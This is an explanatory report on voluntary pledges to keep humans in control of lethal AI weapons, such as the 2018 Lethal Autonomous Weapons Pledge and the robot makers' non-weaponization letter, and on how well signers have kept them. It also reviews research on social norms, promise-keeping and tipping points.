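# Public Pledges and Organized Commitments to Keep Humans in Control of AI

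## Human control over AI as a norm, and the groups pledged to keep it

Since 2018, AI researchers, technology companies, their employees and some professional bodies have publicly promised to keep certain decisions in human hands, above all the decision to kill a person. These promises mostly lack legal backing. No treaty deals specifically with weapons that choose their own targets, although the general laws of war cover them. In November 2026, the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty on arms that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately, gave themselves two more years to draft an instrument. They did not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding one, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

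Until states go further, keeping a person in charge depends on military habit, general law and what people have promised each other. It is unclear whether the practice would last if enough people made that promise, or would only end later.

### Control, the loop and the weapon

Human control means that a person with the authority, information and time to decide either makes a consequential decision or can stop it. For example, the close-in weapon systems that defend warships fire automatically at incoming missiles without approval for each shot, but an operator watches them and can cancel or suspend an attack, as the International Committee of the Red Cross explains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026).

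Human control requires authority, information and time, and a system can fail on any one of them. On authority, Human Rights Watch (2026) urged states to keep a passage in the draft UN text that calls for oversight by a "responsible chain of command". On information and time, Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* argues that the user has to understand both the weapon and where it operates, and that the weapon may have to work at human speed. Careful planning beforehand does not make up for a lack of control during use.

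A human in the loop is a narrower arrangement, in which a system cannot act until a person approves the action. The usual example is a remotely operated drone, whose operator can keep every decision about targets and force. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) contrasts such drones with autonomous weapons on this point.

Having a human in the loop is different from having human control. An officer who supervises a close-in gun is outside the loop, because the gun fires without waiting for approval, but has control if there is time to stop it. A person can also be in the loop and control very little. *Joint statement; AI-accelerated warfare must stop*, published by the Association for Progressive Communications in June 2026, warns of this, arguing that AI in military targeting is becoming a means of "rubber-stamping killing at speed and at scale". If this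 is right, an army could keep a promise to have a human in every loop and still lose human control.

A lethal autonomous weapon selects and attacks people without a human decision on the particular attack. According to the ICRC, a person activates an autonomous weapon, which then strikes when its sensors detect heat, movement, shape, weight or radar signals that fit a general "target profile". The user cannot know in advance who or what will fit the profile, or exactly when and where. Some loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find a target, already work this way. One released over a road with a profile that matches people would be a lethal autonomous weapon. Autonomous weapons do not require AI; the ICRC counts mines as a simple type.

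Definitions of lethal autonomous weapons differ. Conn's *AI Companies, Researchers, Engineers, Scientists, Entrepreneurs, and Others Sign Pledge* (2018) excludes drones under human control, and also systems that only defend against other weapons, on the ground that "lethal" implies killing a human. The CCW Group of Governmental Experts' draft *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025) is broader. It covers any weapon that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention in those tasks, including one used only to destroy objects. In September 2026, 128 countries agreed on a text that defines these weapons, as AFP reported in The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

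The ICRC excludes "decision support systems", the software that helps a human choose targets. By most definitions this software is not a weapon, so a company can sell it without making an autonomous weapon, even if the human who uses it approves everything it recommends.

### What makes a rule a norm

A norm is a rule of behaviour that people follow because they expect others to follow it and to disapprove of breaches. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri gave the idea an exact form. Take a rule R, a type of situation S and a population P. For Bicchieri (2006), in *The Rules We Live By*, R is a social norm in P if a large enough part of P knows that R applies in S and prefers to follow it on two conditions:

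- They believe that enough people in P do follow R (the empirical expectation).
- They believe that enough people in P expect them to follow R and, for some of them, that those people may punish a breach (the normative expectation).

People with this conditional preference are conditional followers. They become actual followers only when they believe both conditions hold. A norm can therefore exist in a population that has stopped following it, because everybody would follow it again if they thought the others would.

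This is different from asking whether people think the rule is right. Bicchieri describes a society in which many people condemn bribery and the law forbids it, yet bribery is common. Likewise, a large majority in favour of a rule of human control would not show whether anyone follows it.

The prisoner's dilemma shows how the two expectations change a player's choice. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In Bicchieri's version, both get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets nothing. A player who cares only about these payoffs always defects, because defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other does. Someone who follows a norm of cooperation ranks mutual cooperation first, then mutual defection, then defecting alone, and cooperating alone last. This player does best to cooperate if the other will cooperate, and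 to defect if the other will defect. The same reasoning applies to two AI suppliers if cooperating means refusing to sell a weapon that attacks people without a human decision. If both follow the norm in Bicchieri's sense, each refuses only as long as it expects the other to refuse, so a rumour that one has signed a contract to sell such a weapon may be enough to make the other stop refusing.

Members of a committed group keep to one behaviour whatever others do, so for them the rule works more like a moral rule than a social norm. Most public pledges are written this way, with no clause about what competitors do. The signers may still be conditional followers who signed while the conditions looked good, and this becomes clear only when others leave.

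The first expectation for a norm of human control is mostly met. The ICRC reports that human operators who can intervene supervise almost all autonomous weapons in real time, with mines the large exception, and that armies use most of these weapons only where there are no civilians. It also sees armies loosening these limits. On the second expectation, the ICRC counted 163 states behind a UN resolution in 2026 that called for negotiations on an instrument. That is a lot of declared approval, though a vote for negotiations commits a government to little.

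The first expectation still poses a difficulty because outsiders rarely see who decided what in a particular strike. A News notes that public information does not always establish how far humans took part in individual attacks. Bicchieri conjectures that norms of private behaviour may outlive other norms because nobody observes the breaches, and then decay very fast once people learn how common the breaches are. If this holds for weapons, the norm of human control could appear strong until shortly before it fails.

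Public pledges are much better evidence of what people approve of than of what they do. People often misjudge what others think. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) cites a survey in which all the landlords said they would rent to an unmarried couple but guessed that only half of other landlords would. A long public list of names can correct such an error by showing readers how many others endorse the rule. But a signature shows only that someone endorsed the rule when they signed, and, as Bicchieri points out, people can endorse a rule in public and still often break it in private.

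### Tipping points, and the difference between holding and postponing

Norms sometimes disappear quickly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls sudden changes in settled behaviour poorly understood and gives the example of smoking in public without asking, which used to be normal and became unacceptable. Tipping points explain some of these changes. When the share of people following a norm falls below the tipping point, the remaining followers who aren't committed to it abandon it too.

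Suppose that ten firms keep a rule, and each will keep it as long as at least seven do. The rule survives if three firms drop out, but if a fourth leaves, the remaining six abandon it too. The tipping point here is 70 per cent. In real populations, people differ in how many others they count as enough, as Bicchieri stresses, and in how many others they believe there are. A collapse may therefore happen in stages, and nobody can determine the tipping point in advance. Firms that would keep the rule even if no others did do not leave at any stage, which is why a committed group might matter.

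Committed people can also replace an old norm with a new one. The share of a group they must make up to do so is called the critical mass, and one 2018 experiment put it at about 25 per cent. The share needed to defend a norm may be different.

A group that defends a norm can either hold it or postpone its loss. Holding a norm means keeping it stable under the pressure it faces for as long as the group stays committed. Postponing its loss means making the norm last longer without removing the conditions that will end it.

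In the quiet carriage of a commuter train, a few regulars never make phone calls, whatever anyone else does, and they frown at people who do. The other passengers keep quiet as long as the carriage is mostly quiet. If there are enough regulars, each morning's newcomers find the carriage silent and keep quiet too, and the norm lasts until the regulars give up or retire. If the railway keeps adding seats and fills them with people who have calls to make, the same regulars still slow the change, because more callers have to board before the carriage turns noisy. But they don't stop the callers from boarding, so the carriage eventually does turn noisy.

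During a calm period, an outside observer sees no sign of trouble whether or not anyone is upholding a norm such as human control over AI. The norm's survival for some years is therefore poor evidence that anyone is upholding it. Judging this also requires knowing whether the pressure against the norm has levelled off or is still growing, and how much of that pressure the pledged group can affect.

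### Who promises what, and to whom

Commitments to human control of AI take three forms, which differ in who makes the commitment, who can hold them to it, and what happens if they break it.

Individuals or organizations that sign a pledge of abstention promise the public, and in effect one another, not to do a certain thing. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank on the risks of powerful technologies, organized the *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* (2018), whose signers say that they will neither take part in nor support the making, trade or use of such weapons. The text contains no penalty. Signers who break the pledge risk their reputation, through the informal punishments that Bicchieri lists for broken norms, from gossip to open censure and ostracism. These work only if somebody notices the breach and the signer cares what that person thinks.

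An employee protest is aimed only at the employer. Workers demand that it refuse or drop a contract and promise, often implicitly, that some of them will leave if it does not. An employer that ignores them loses staff and gets bad publicity, but the workers who resign usually face consequences first. Signing an open letter does not commit anyone to resign, so management has to guess how many signers would leave. Google's managers gave way to such a protest in 2018 and resisted another in 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*).

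In a professional declaration, a body that represents an occupation states what its members must or must not do. The body addresses patients, clients and the public on behalf of all its members, including those who may never have read or signed the text. The consequences of a breach depend on whether anyone with power over careers adopts the rule. If a licensing authority writes it into its own code, a member who breaks it can lose the right to practise. Otherwise, the member faces only the disapproval of colleagues. This form therefore suits medicine better than software, because an AI engineer expelled from a learned society can keep working on the same system.

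Many public statements on AI are not promises by their signers. According to DSIAC's *Elon Musk, Google DeepMind Founders, and Others Sign Pledge* (2018), some signers of that pledge had earlier signed letters asking the United Nations to consider new rules, but did not bind themselves until 2018. Of the eight pledges, protests and statements in the table, only three concern the speaker's own conduct, and Google withdrew one of those in February 2025.

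| Date | Commitment | Who made it | Promise or demand | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Protest against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to analyse drone footage | Google employees | Demand that Google leave the programme | Nolan |
| 2018 | Google's AI principles | Google | Promise not to develop AI for weapons | Nolan |
| July 2018 | Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge | Over 160 organizations and 2,400 individuals at launch | Promise to take no part in such weapons | Conn |
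| September 2025 | Statement on Superintelligence | 134,015 signers by 2026 | Demand for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is scientific consensus on safety and public support | Future of Life Institute |
| Early 2026 | Refusal of "any lawful use" terms, which let a government use an AI system for every legal purpose | Anthropic, an AI company | Refusal to supply the Pentagon on those terms | Nolan |
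| March 2026 | Pro-Human AI Declaration | A coalition of signers | Demand that AI serve humanity | Future of Life Institute |
| Spring 2026 | Open letter against a classified Pentagon contract | Close to 600 Google employees at first | Demand that Google refuse the contract | Nolan |
| June 2026 | *AI-accelerated warfare must stop* | Organizations and individuals | Demand that companies and states stop supplying AI for military targeting and attack | Association for Progressive Communications |

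## What the 2018 autonomous weapons pledge binds its signers to

Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, announced the Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge at an AI conference in Stockholm on 18 July 2018. By then, roughly 2,400 people from 90 countries and more than 160 organizations from 36 countries had signed, according to Conn. The individual signers included Elon Musk, the AI researchers Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, and Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind. DeepMind, University College London and the robot maker Clearpath signed as organizations. The list stayed open, and by August 2026 the Future of Life Institute listed 5,218 signatures.

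### The text, clause by clause

The signers hold that nobody should ever leave "the decision to take a human life" to a machine. Their moral reason is that if a machine decides, the blame falls on people who did not make the decision, or on nobody. Their practical reason is that these weapons take away the risk and difficulty of killing and make killing harder to trace, so one group acting alone could start an arms race that governments have no means of managing. If states found a reliable way to inspect each other's weapons, the practical reason would weaken but the moral one would not, and people who signed for different reasons might no longer agree.

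This moral claim is broader than the promise that follows it. Someone who holds it could well object to an officer who approves a machine's choice of targets without scrutiny, but the promise covers only lethal autonomous weapons, which exclude systems that require human approval.

Next, the signers call on governments for norms, regulations and laws against the weapons. With these "currently being absent", they say they will hold themselves to a high standard. The promise therefore substitutes for a missing law, and it is unclear whether it would still apply if a weak law were passed. If a treaty allowed autonomous attacks on crewed vehicles, one signer could argue that the promise had ended because a law now existed, and another that it still held. The text has no end date, which supports the second argument.

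The promise itself concerns four activities: developing lethal autonomous weapons, manufacturing them, trading in them and using them. The signers will "neither participate in nor support" any of these. Participation is fairly clear. An engineer who writes the code that selects human targets participates in development, and a dealer who sells the finished weapon participates in trade. "Support" is much harder, because the text has no definition of it. There are at least three ways to read it:

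- *Purpose.* A signer supports the weapons only by setting out to help a project that makes or uses them.
- *Knowledge.* A signer also supports them by supplying something while expecting the buyer to put it in such a weapon.
- *Contribution.* A signer supports them by doing anything that makes them easier to build or buy.

Under the contribution reading, signers would break the pledge by publishing a good method for recognizing images or by paying taxes in a country that orders the weapons. Hardly any signer can have meant that. The text leaves open whether a violation requires purpose or only knowledge, and most disputes about the pledge since 2026 have been over that question.

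Nobody monitors the signers, and each of them decides alone whether a given job counts as support. The text has no procedure for withdrawing and no penalty, so any penalty has to come from outside. Earlier in 2018, dozens of AI and robotics experts boycotted KAIST, a South Korean research university, over its reported work with a defence firm (Meyer, 2018, *Top AI Researchers—Including Elon Musk—Pledge to Never, Ever Help Anyone*). The university denied that it was working on killer robots and promised to do no research on autonomous weapons "lacking meaningful human control". That boycott had one named target, a plain demand and consequences that the university felt. The pledge does not commit its signers to take similar action against each other.

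### Four hard cases

Suppose a signer helps train a general-purpose language model in 2024, and her employer sells it to an army in 2026. On the purpose reading, she has not broken the pledge. On the knowledge reading, her work in 2024 did not break it either, because she had no reason to expect the sale. But if she keeps improving the model after the sale and expects the army to build it into weapons that choose human targets, her new work counts as support on the knowledge reading. She may never find out whether the army does this, though, because armies keep such uses secret.

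In April 2026 Google agreed to supply its AI to the Pentagon for classified work. Alex Turner, a research scientist who left Google DeepMind over the deal, says its wording on autonomous weapons is not binding. Hassabis, then Google DeepMind's chief executive, had signed the pledge as an individual. Turner reports that Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist, and Shane Legg, another DeepMind co-founder, had also signed. Executives bear more responsibility than researchers because they direct staff and money and can sometimes stop a sale. An executive who approves the sale of a lethal autonomous weapon takes part in its trade, even without helping to build it. Selling a general model to an army that might build such a weapon is less direct involvement. The pledge does not cover what an executive should do after arguing against a contract and losing.

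Google had owned DeepMind since 2014 when DeepMind signed the pledge, but Google did not sign and is not bound by its subsidiary's promise. According to Turner, DeepMind's founders tried and failed to obtain a partly independent legal structure. The unit now builds the Gemini models, which Google sells, under a head who reports to Google's chief executive. Because DeepMind did not control what Google did with its work, it could keep its promise, on the knowledge reading, only by withholding work that Google is entitled to demand.

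Musk signed the pledge in 2018. In February 2026, Bloomberg's *SpaceX to Compete in Pentagon Contest for Autonomous Drone Tech* reported, citing unnamed sources, that his company SpaceX and its AI subsidiary xAI had entered a secret contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms. Reuters could not verify the report, and the companies did not immediately respond to its questions.

The contest has a $100 million prize and runs for six months in five phases. Entrants write software that turns spoken commands into digital instructions and coordinates drone swarms in the air and at sea. According to The Decoder, the Pentagon's description of the later phases includes acquiring targets and eventually engaging them. OpenAI has limited its part to the voice control, while xAI is working on the whole project.

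A drone swarm is a lethal autonomous weapon if it chooses whom to attack on a general order, but not if it attacks only the people or vehicles its operator names. The public descriptions fit both designs, so they do not prove that Musk has broken his promise. He is still closer to a breach than the Google executives, because his companies are working on a weapon rather than a general model that may end up in one. Tangermann, in *SpaceX Angling for Military Contract to Produce Drone Swarms*, presents the contest as a reversal of the position Musk took when he signed. That is a fair description of his attitude, but whether he has broken the promise depends on the swarm's design, which outsiders have not seen.

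Google entered the same contest and left it on 11 February 2026. Bloomberg saw records showing that an internal ethics review came before the decision (*Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing*, 2026). Signatures are a poor guide to who will refuse which contract, since Google had dropped its public ban on weapons work a year earlier, while the companies of a man who had signed the pledge reportedly stayed in.

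### The robot makers' narrower promise

If the 2018 pledge is weak because its wording is loose, a promise about a particular product should be stronger. Six robot makers signed an open letter containing such a promise in October 2022: Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Boston Dynamics, Clearpath, Open Robotics and Unitree. In *General Purpose Robots Should Not Be Weaponized* (ANYbotics), they promise not to weaponize their "advanced-mobility general-purpose robots" or the related software, and not to support others in doing so. The best-known robots of this type are four-legged "robot dogs".

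Unlike the 2018 pledge, the makers' 2022 promise applies whether or not a person is in control. A robot dog whose rifle a soldier fires by remote control would breach the 2022 promise but not the 2018 one. But the 2022 promise covers only the makers' own products, and the makers say they do not object to existing technologies that states use to defend themselves and uphold their laws.

The robot makers promise to review what customers intend to do with the robots "when possible", a duty the 2018 signers did not take on. They also promise to look into technical features that could reduce the risk.

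The makers had a business reason to make and keep this promise, since it also protected their sales. Robert Playter, then the head of Boston Dynamics, told Axios in *Boston Dynamics pledges not to weaponize its robots* (2022) that he was worried about people attaching weapons to robots they had bought. He argued that the public had to trust the technology before it would accept it.

The record of the Chinese signer, Unitree, is the best test of the letter so far. Kharon, a company that sells data on business risks, has traced several appearances of its robots in military settings:

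- In November 2023, US Marines armed a Unitree robot with a rocket launcher and tested it.
- In May 2024, Chinese state television showed Unitree robots in an exercise with Cambodia, beside armed drones and soldiers.
- In April 2025, the Chinese military released a video in which a robot with a Unitree logo fires an automatic rifle.
- In July 2025, a college in Chongqing showed two armed Unitree robots in military training, one with a rifle and one with a rocket launcher.

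Janes, a publisher of defence intelligence, also reported on the exercise in Cambodia, where the Chinese army presented its robot dogs as equipment for reconnaissance and combat.

None of this shows that Unitree armed a robot. The company has said it does not sell to China's military, and Kharon could not establish how the army got the machines. Getting them would not have been difficult, because Unitree sells robot dogs for less than $3,000. The Marines' test is good evidence that a buyer can arm one without the maker's help.

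The promise to review customers looks weaker. Kharon found at least eight universities among Unitree's customers that hold licences for classified defence research or production. One of them, North University of China, stated in documents from December 2022, two months after the letter, that its Unitree purchase was for "weapon science and technology" applications. It is not known whether Unitree saw those documents or asked about the purpose. But the university is known for weapons research, so even a brief review should have led the company to ask.

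Although a more precise text made the conduct easier to judge, because people can see a logo on an armed robot but not a language model inside a classified network, it made no one responsible for judging it. Austin Wang of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, told Kharon that Chinese rules of March 2025 bar Unitree from disclosing what it knows about the army's use of its robots. Armies can also buy from companies that made no such pledge, such as the American company Ghost Robotics, which Futurism contrasts with Boston Dynamics.

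### Explain, renounce or quit

Turner turned the vagueness of "support" into a challenge to the people who had signed. In an essay of mid-2026 he argued roughly as follows:

1. The signer promised neither to take part in nor to support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons.
2. The signer's company now supplies its best AI to a military that wants such weapons, on terms that do not rule them out.
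3. The signer knows this and continues to build the AI.
4. That amounts to support, even if the company never learns what the military does with it.
5. The signer therefore has three honest options: explain publicly how staying fits the pledge, say publicly that they no longer hold to it and why, or quit.
6. A signer who stays and keeps quiet teaches everyone who bargains with such people that they will not act even on their clearest commitment. Their next promise is worth less, and eventually their promises are worth nothing.

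One could reply that not forbidding a use is different from supporting it. A steelmaker that sells to an arms factory without conditions has not joined the arms trade in any ordinary sense, and a general AI model has far more uses than steel. Turner anticipates this reply and answers that "a blindfold does not absolve responsibility", since in his view the contract only keeps the signer from being certain.

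The reply is strong when the seller has no reason to expect the harmful use. It is weaker here because the Pentagon had been pressing AI companies to drop their restrictions on autonomous weapons, and a seller that agrees to leave out a restriction after such a request has done so deliberately. Even so, a buyer may want a restriction removed without planning to do what it forbids. It may just not want a supplier to decide which lawful missions it can carry out. On the knowledge reading, then, whether a signer at Google is supporting the weapons depends on how likely that signer thinks the use is, while on the purpose reading there is no breach.

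But even if the reply succeeds, it answers only the demand to quit. Turner's point about silence depends only on a reasonable outsider seeing a conflict between the promise and the job, not on the fourth premise. A signer who believes that a contract without restrictions does not count as support can explain this in a paragraph, and readers can then judge the pledge by that explanation. Few of the 2018 signers can have expected to owe anyone an explanation, but without one, the public cannot tell whether a signer reads the pledge narrowly or has abandoned it.

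Some signers could answer that they stay at their companies to influence decisions, and some evidence supports them. Google left the drone contest after an ethics review, which someone inside the company had to conduct. In March 2026 Dean signed a court brief backing the AI company Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon, which he could do more effectively as a current Google executive than as a former one. An executive who speaks publicly about a contract can also lose the influence they stayed to use.

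Turner responds by asking what the influence achieved. He sees the classified contract as perhaps the clearest test that Google's AI work will ever face, and it contained no binding limits. He infers that Dean never threatened to leave, since he would have expected such a threat to produce at least some binding terms. That inference is shaky, because threats sometimes fail and outsiders do not know what the terms would have been otherwise. Turner also acknowledges that Hassabis's presence may have prevented something worse.

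The case for staying has another weakness, regardless of what happened at Google. It rests on consequences, but the signers made an unconditional promise, with no exception for people who support the weapons a little in order to prevent more of them. Someone who stays for the sake of influence may be doing the right thing, but on the knowledge reading they are setting the promise aside, and under Turner's second option they would admit that. It would also help if they stated beforehand what would make them leave, because otherwise the same argument would justify staying equally well after every contract.

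Dean left Google in August 2026. He founded a company called Discovery Loop with several Google colleagues, and Google will invest in it and provide its cloud computing, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*. Hassabis gave up running Google DeepMind in the same reshuffle but stayed on as its chairman. Dean said in an interview that he left for greater freedom to pursue scientific discoveries. Turner added a note to his essay crediting Dean with honouring the pledge, but acknowledged that no public information ties the departure to the Pentagon contract. Dean's conduct now fits his promise better than it did in July, but this single case cannot show whether the promise influenced him, because nobody can observe what he would have done had he never signed.

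### Experiments on keeping promises

Experimenters can settle whether small promises change behavior by comparing people who made one with people who did not. Much of this work uses social dilemmas, which are games like the prisoner's dilemma, often with more than two players. Players cooperate much more when they can talk beforehand. *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (2009), a meta-analysis of 45 effect sizes, found that average cooperation was about one standard deviation higher with communication than without (d = 1.01), which is a large effect for psychology.

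Talking could increase cooperation because it makes people feel like a group, or because they promise each other to cooperate. To separate these explanations, Kerr and Kaufman-Gilliland (1994), in *Communication, Commitment, and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, varied whether group members could talk and how much an act of cooperation would help the group. If group feeling were the cause, discussion should matter more when cooperating does more good. If people were keeping their word, the effect of discussion should stay the same, because a promise binds however useful keeping it is. The experiment found that the effect did stay the same, and other analyses gave more direct evidence that members made commitments and honoured them. In two further experiments, *The Effects of Communication and Commitment in a Public-Goods Social Dilemma* (1994) compared several kinds of pledge with no pledge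 and found that pledging raised cooperation.

In such games, players may make promises to win the others' cooperation, as *Most People Keep Their Word Rather Than Their Money* points out, so the effect may not come from promising itself. In *Promises on the go*, Kanngiesser, Serko and Woike (2023) therefore tested promises without other players. They gave German students €4 in a university cafeteria and had some of them promise to pay back at least half. Breaking the promise had no foreseeable consequences, for their reputation or otherwise. Even so, 63 per cent kept it. In a control group that simply decided whether to return any money, only 22 per cent did.

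Why people keep such promises matters for a norm. In *Self-Conscious or Fear of Hurting Another’s Feeling?*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2020) used a trust game to test whether people keep their word because others expect it or because they have made the rule their own. Promises raised cooperation, and the results fitted only the second explanation. If that carries over to public pledges, signing could turn some conditional followers of the norm into committed ones, though one laboratory game is weak evidence for this.

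Outside games the effects are less impressive. *Commitment and Behavior Change* (Lokhorst, Werner and colleagues, 2013) pooled environmental studies in which people committed to some behaviour. It found that commitments change behaviour in the short and long term, most clearly in comparison with people who received no treatment. It also described earlier results as mixed and the reasons for the effect as poorly understood.

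The largest test is an online study of 21,506 people in Britain and the United States. Participants earned money and then reported their earnings, on which they owed 35 per cent tax. Young explains that they could lie without repercussions. The researchers compared 21 honesty oaths with no oath. Aarhus University's *Can honesty oaths curb dishonesty?* reports that ten of the oaths raised tax compliance by between 4.5 and 8.5 percentage points. The other 11 showed no significant effect. The best oath nearly halved evasion, but experts could not predict which oaths would work best. The wording of a promise evidently matters, and people who draft pledges shouldn't trust their own sense of which wording is strong.

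There is also contrary evidence. *Communication, commitment, and deception in social dilemmas* describes an experiment in which strangers played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with no fixed end. They cooperated less when they could publicly commit to an action. Rival AI companies, which deal with the same customers year after year, resemble those players more than they resemble students in a cafeteria.

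All these promises were also much easier to interpret than the 2018 pledge. The students knew what paying back €2 meant, had the money in their hands and had to decide soon. A signer at an AI company has to work out what "support" means for a contract somebody else negotiated, perhaps eight years after signing and with a career at stake. The experiments are most relevant to clear cases under the pledge, such as an engineer whose manager asks for targeting code. A promise probably makes refusal more likely in those cases, though most signers may be people who would have refused anyway.

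An employee who signed the pledge is also committed to colleagues and an employer. The meta-analysis *Committed Dishonesty* found that committing to a norm, for example by signing an oath, makes people slightly more honest, while feeling committed to other people makes them slightly less honest. These commitments conflict when a signer's team wants an autonomous weapons contract.

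## How a committed minority overturns a norm

A signer who refuses to work on such a contract may be the only person on the team to do so. Whether colleagues join depends partly on how many others each wants to see refuse first. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, called this number a person's threshold, the point at which the benefits of joining begin to exceed the costs for that person. His main example was a riot, where the risk of arrest falls as more people take part, but he also applied the idea to strikes. Teachers without tenure should have higher thresholds for striking than tenured teachers, because they have more to lose if few others strike.

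### Granovetter's crowd

Imagine 100 people in a square, each of whom will riot once a certain number of others are rioting. This threshold is 0 for one person, 1 for the next, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. The person with threshold 1 then joins, which brings in the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 are rioting.

If someone with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, the same window breaks, but nobody else will join after seeing only one rioter, so the riot ends there. A newspaper would report a mob of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second, although 99 of the 100 people are the same. Granovetter concluded that it is risky to infer what people want from what their group does.

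A committed person in this model is someone with a threshold of 0. If the person with threshold 99 in the second crowd became a second instigator, the two people with threshold 2 would join, and the riot would again spread to everybody. The critical mass in that crowd is therefore two. If all the uncommitted people had a threshold of 40, the critical mass would be 40.

The general rule is short. Let *F*(*x*) be the share of people whose threshold is *x* or lower, and *r*(*t*) the share who have joined by time *t*. Then

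*r*(*t* + 1) = *F*(*r*(*t*))

If 60 per cent of people have joined by now, everyone with a threshold of 60 per cent or less will have joined by the next period. The process stops when the share of people with a threshold of *r* or less, *F*(*r*), equals the share who have already joined, *r*, because then nobody's threshold is newly met.

Granovetter applied the rule to crowds of 100 whose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25. At most about six people riot until the standard deviation of the thresholds passes roughly 12.2, when the number jumps to nearly 100. The average threshold is the same before and after the jump, so a survey of average attitudes among, say, AI engineers would not show how close they were to a mass refusal.

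Friendship also affects who joins. A person with a threshold of 50 per cent would stay out of a riot if 48 people in a crowd of 100 were rioting. But if the person had 20 friends in the crowd, 15 of them rioting, and counted each friend double, the share would look like 63 out of 120, or 52.5 per cent, and the person would join.

Cascades this sensitive to one person should be almost impossible to predict. But Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that cascades are less fragile when people behave a little randomly, presumably because someone who joins slightly early can fill a gap in the thresholds.

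### The experiment behind the 25 per cent

Thresholds are hard to observe, so it was long unclear whether real groups have a critical mass. *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) tested this by varying the size of a committed minority. The study recruited 194 people online and randomly assigned them to ten groups of 20 to 30. Everyone in a group saw the same picture of a face. In each round, players were paired at random and each typed a name for the person in the picture. Both gained 10 cents if the names matched and lost 10 cents if they didn't (Centola and colleagues, 2018, *Supplementary Materials*). Every group settled on a single name, even though players saw only their own and their partners' choices and earned nothing extra for agreement across the whole group.

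At that point a few confederates, players secretly working with the experimenters, all began typing a different name and kept to it. The ten groups formed five pairs. In each pair, confederates made up less than 25 per cent of one group and at least 25 per cent of the other.

In groups where confederates made up less than 25 per cent, some uncommitted players tried the new name but went back to the old one. By the final round, only 6 per cent of uncommitted players, on average, were using the new name. In groups with 25 to 27 per cent confederates, between 72 and 100 per cent of uncommitted players had switched by the end, and at 31 per cent all of them had. In one pair of groups, the minority that succeeded had only one more member than the one that failed.

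This is strong evidence that the game has a tipping point, but weaker evidence of where it lies. There were only ten groups, and none had a minority between 21 per cent, the largest that failed, and 25 per cent, the smallest that succeeded. The exact figure comes from a model that Centola and colleagues fitted to the players' behaviour.

It is not obvious why any player switched. When a quarter of the partners type the new name and the rest type the old one, a player gains an average of 5 cents a round with the old name and loses an average of 5 cents with the new one. But players did not know how many people were using each name. They had to judge from their recent rounds, and by chance a player sometimes met several confederates in a row.

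The model therefore gives each player a memory of the last *M* names that partners used, and the player types whichever was most frequent. Suppose only the confederates, a quarter of the group, use the new name. A player who remembers four partners has about a 5 per cent chance of having heard it from at least three. For a player who remembers 12, the chance of having heard it from at least seven is about 1.4 per cent. Players who switch then expose others to the new name. If the committed minority is large enough, players adopt the new name faster than they switch back.

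A model that assumed players remember about 12 rounds predicted about 80 per cent of their choices. In large simulated populations, a memory of that length puts the tipping point at about 24 per cent. The tipping point falls to a little over 10 per cent with a memory of four rounds and rises to 40 per cent with a memory of 100, while population size barely affects it. If the model carried over to weapons, an army whose officers had watched people approve every strike for decades would be harder to tip than a company founded last year.

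Centola and colleagues do not expect 25 per cent to be a universal value. The threshold depends on features such as memory, and people outside a laboratory can be more emotionally attached to an established behaviour than anyone is to a name for a stranger's face.

### Ten per cent, or a single person

Seven years earlier, *Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities* (Xie, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2011) reported a much lower figure. It used the naming game, a mathematical model of how people come to share a word. Each person keeps a list containing one or both of two names. At every step, a speaker picks a name from their list and says it to a listener. If the name is already on the listener's list, both people delete the other name. If not, the listener adds it. Committed people always say the new name and never change their list.

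Let *a* be the share of uncommitted people who know only the new name, *b* the share who know only the old one, *m* the share who know both, and *p* the committed share. In a large population where anybody can meet anybody, *b* changes at the rate

d*b*/d*t* = −*ab* − *pb* + *mb* + *m*²

The two negative terms represent people who knew only the old name and now know both, having just heard the new one from a convert or a committed person. The positive terms represent people who knew both and return to the old name after meeting someone who knows only that name (*mb*) or someone else who knows both (*m*²).

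When the committed share is below 9.79 per cent, these gains and losses balance while at least 65 per cent of the population still know only the old name. Above 9.79 per cent they never balance, and the old name disappears. In any finite population the committed people eventually win, because a large enough run of luck will sooner or later carry them past the balance point. But below the critical share the expected wait grows exponentially with the size of the population, so a committed 5 per cent of a big population would in practice never win. Above the critical share, the wait grows only with the logarithm of the population's size.

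The two models differ only in how people decide, which explains the gap between 10 and 25 per cent. In the naming game, one successful exchange makes a person forget the other name, whereas players in the 2018 experiment considered about a dozen past rounds. The experiment counts against the 10 per cent figure, since minorities of up to 21 per cent failed to overturn the norm. Xie and colleagues meant their model for opinions that people can change without much sacrifice or without noticing, so it fits slang better than a decision to turn down a contract.

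In *Group interactions modulate critical mass dynamics in social convention*, Iacopini, Petri and colleagues (2021) found that the critical mass can be as small as one person. In their version of the game, a speaker addresses a whole group, which can agree on a name only if all the listeners already know it, and even then the members drop the other name only with a certain probability. The team simulated this game using recorded face-to-face contacts among 327 people at a French high school, who met in groups of two to five. When the probability was about one third, a single committed person converted everybody in 95 per cent of the simulations. When it was 1, so that every possible agreement succeeded, the same person made almost no progress.

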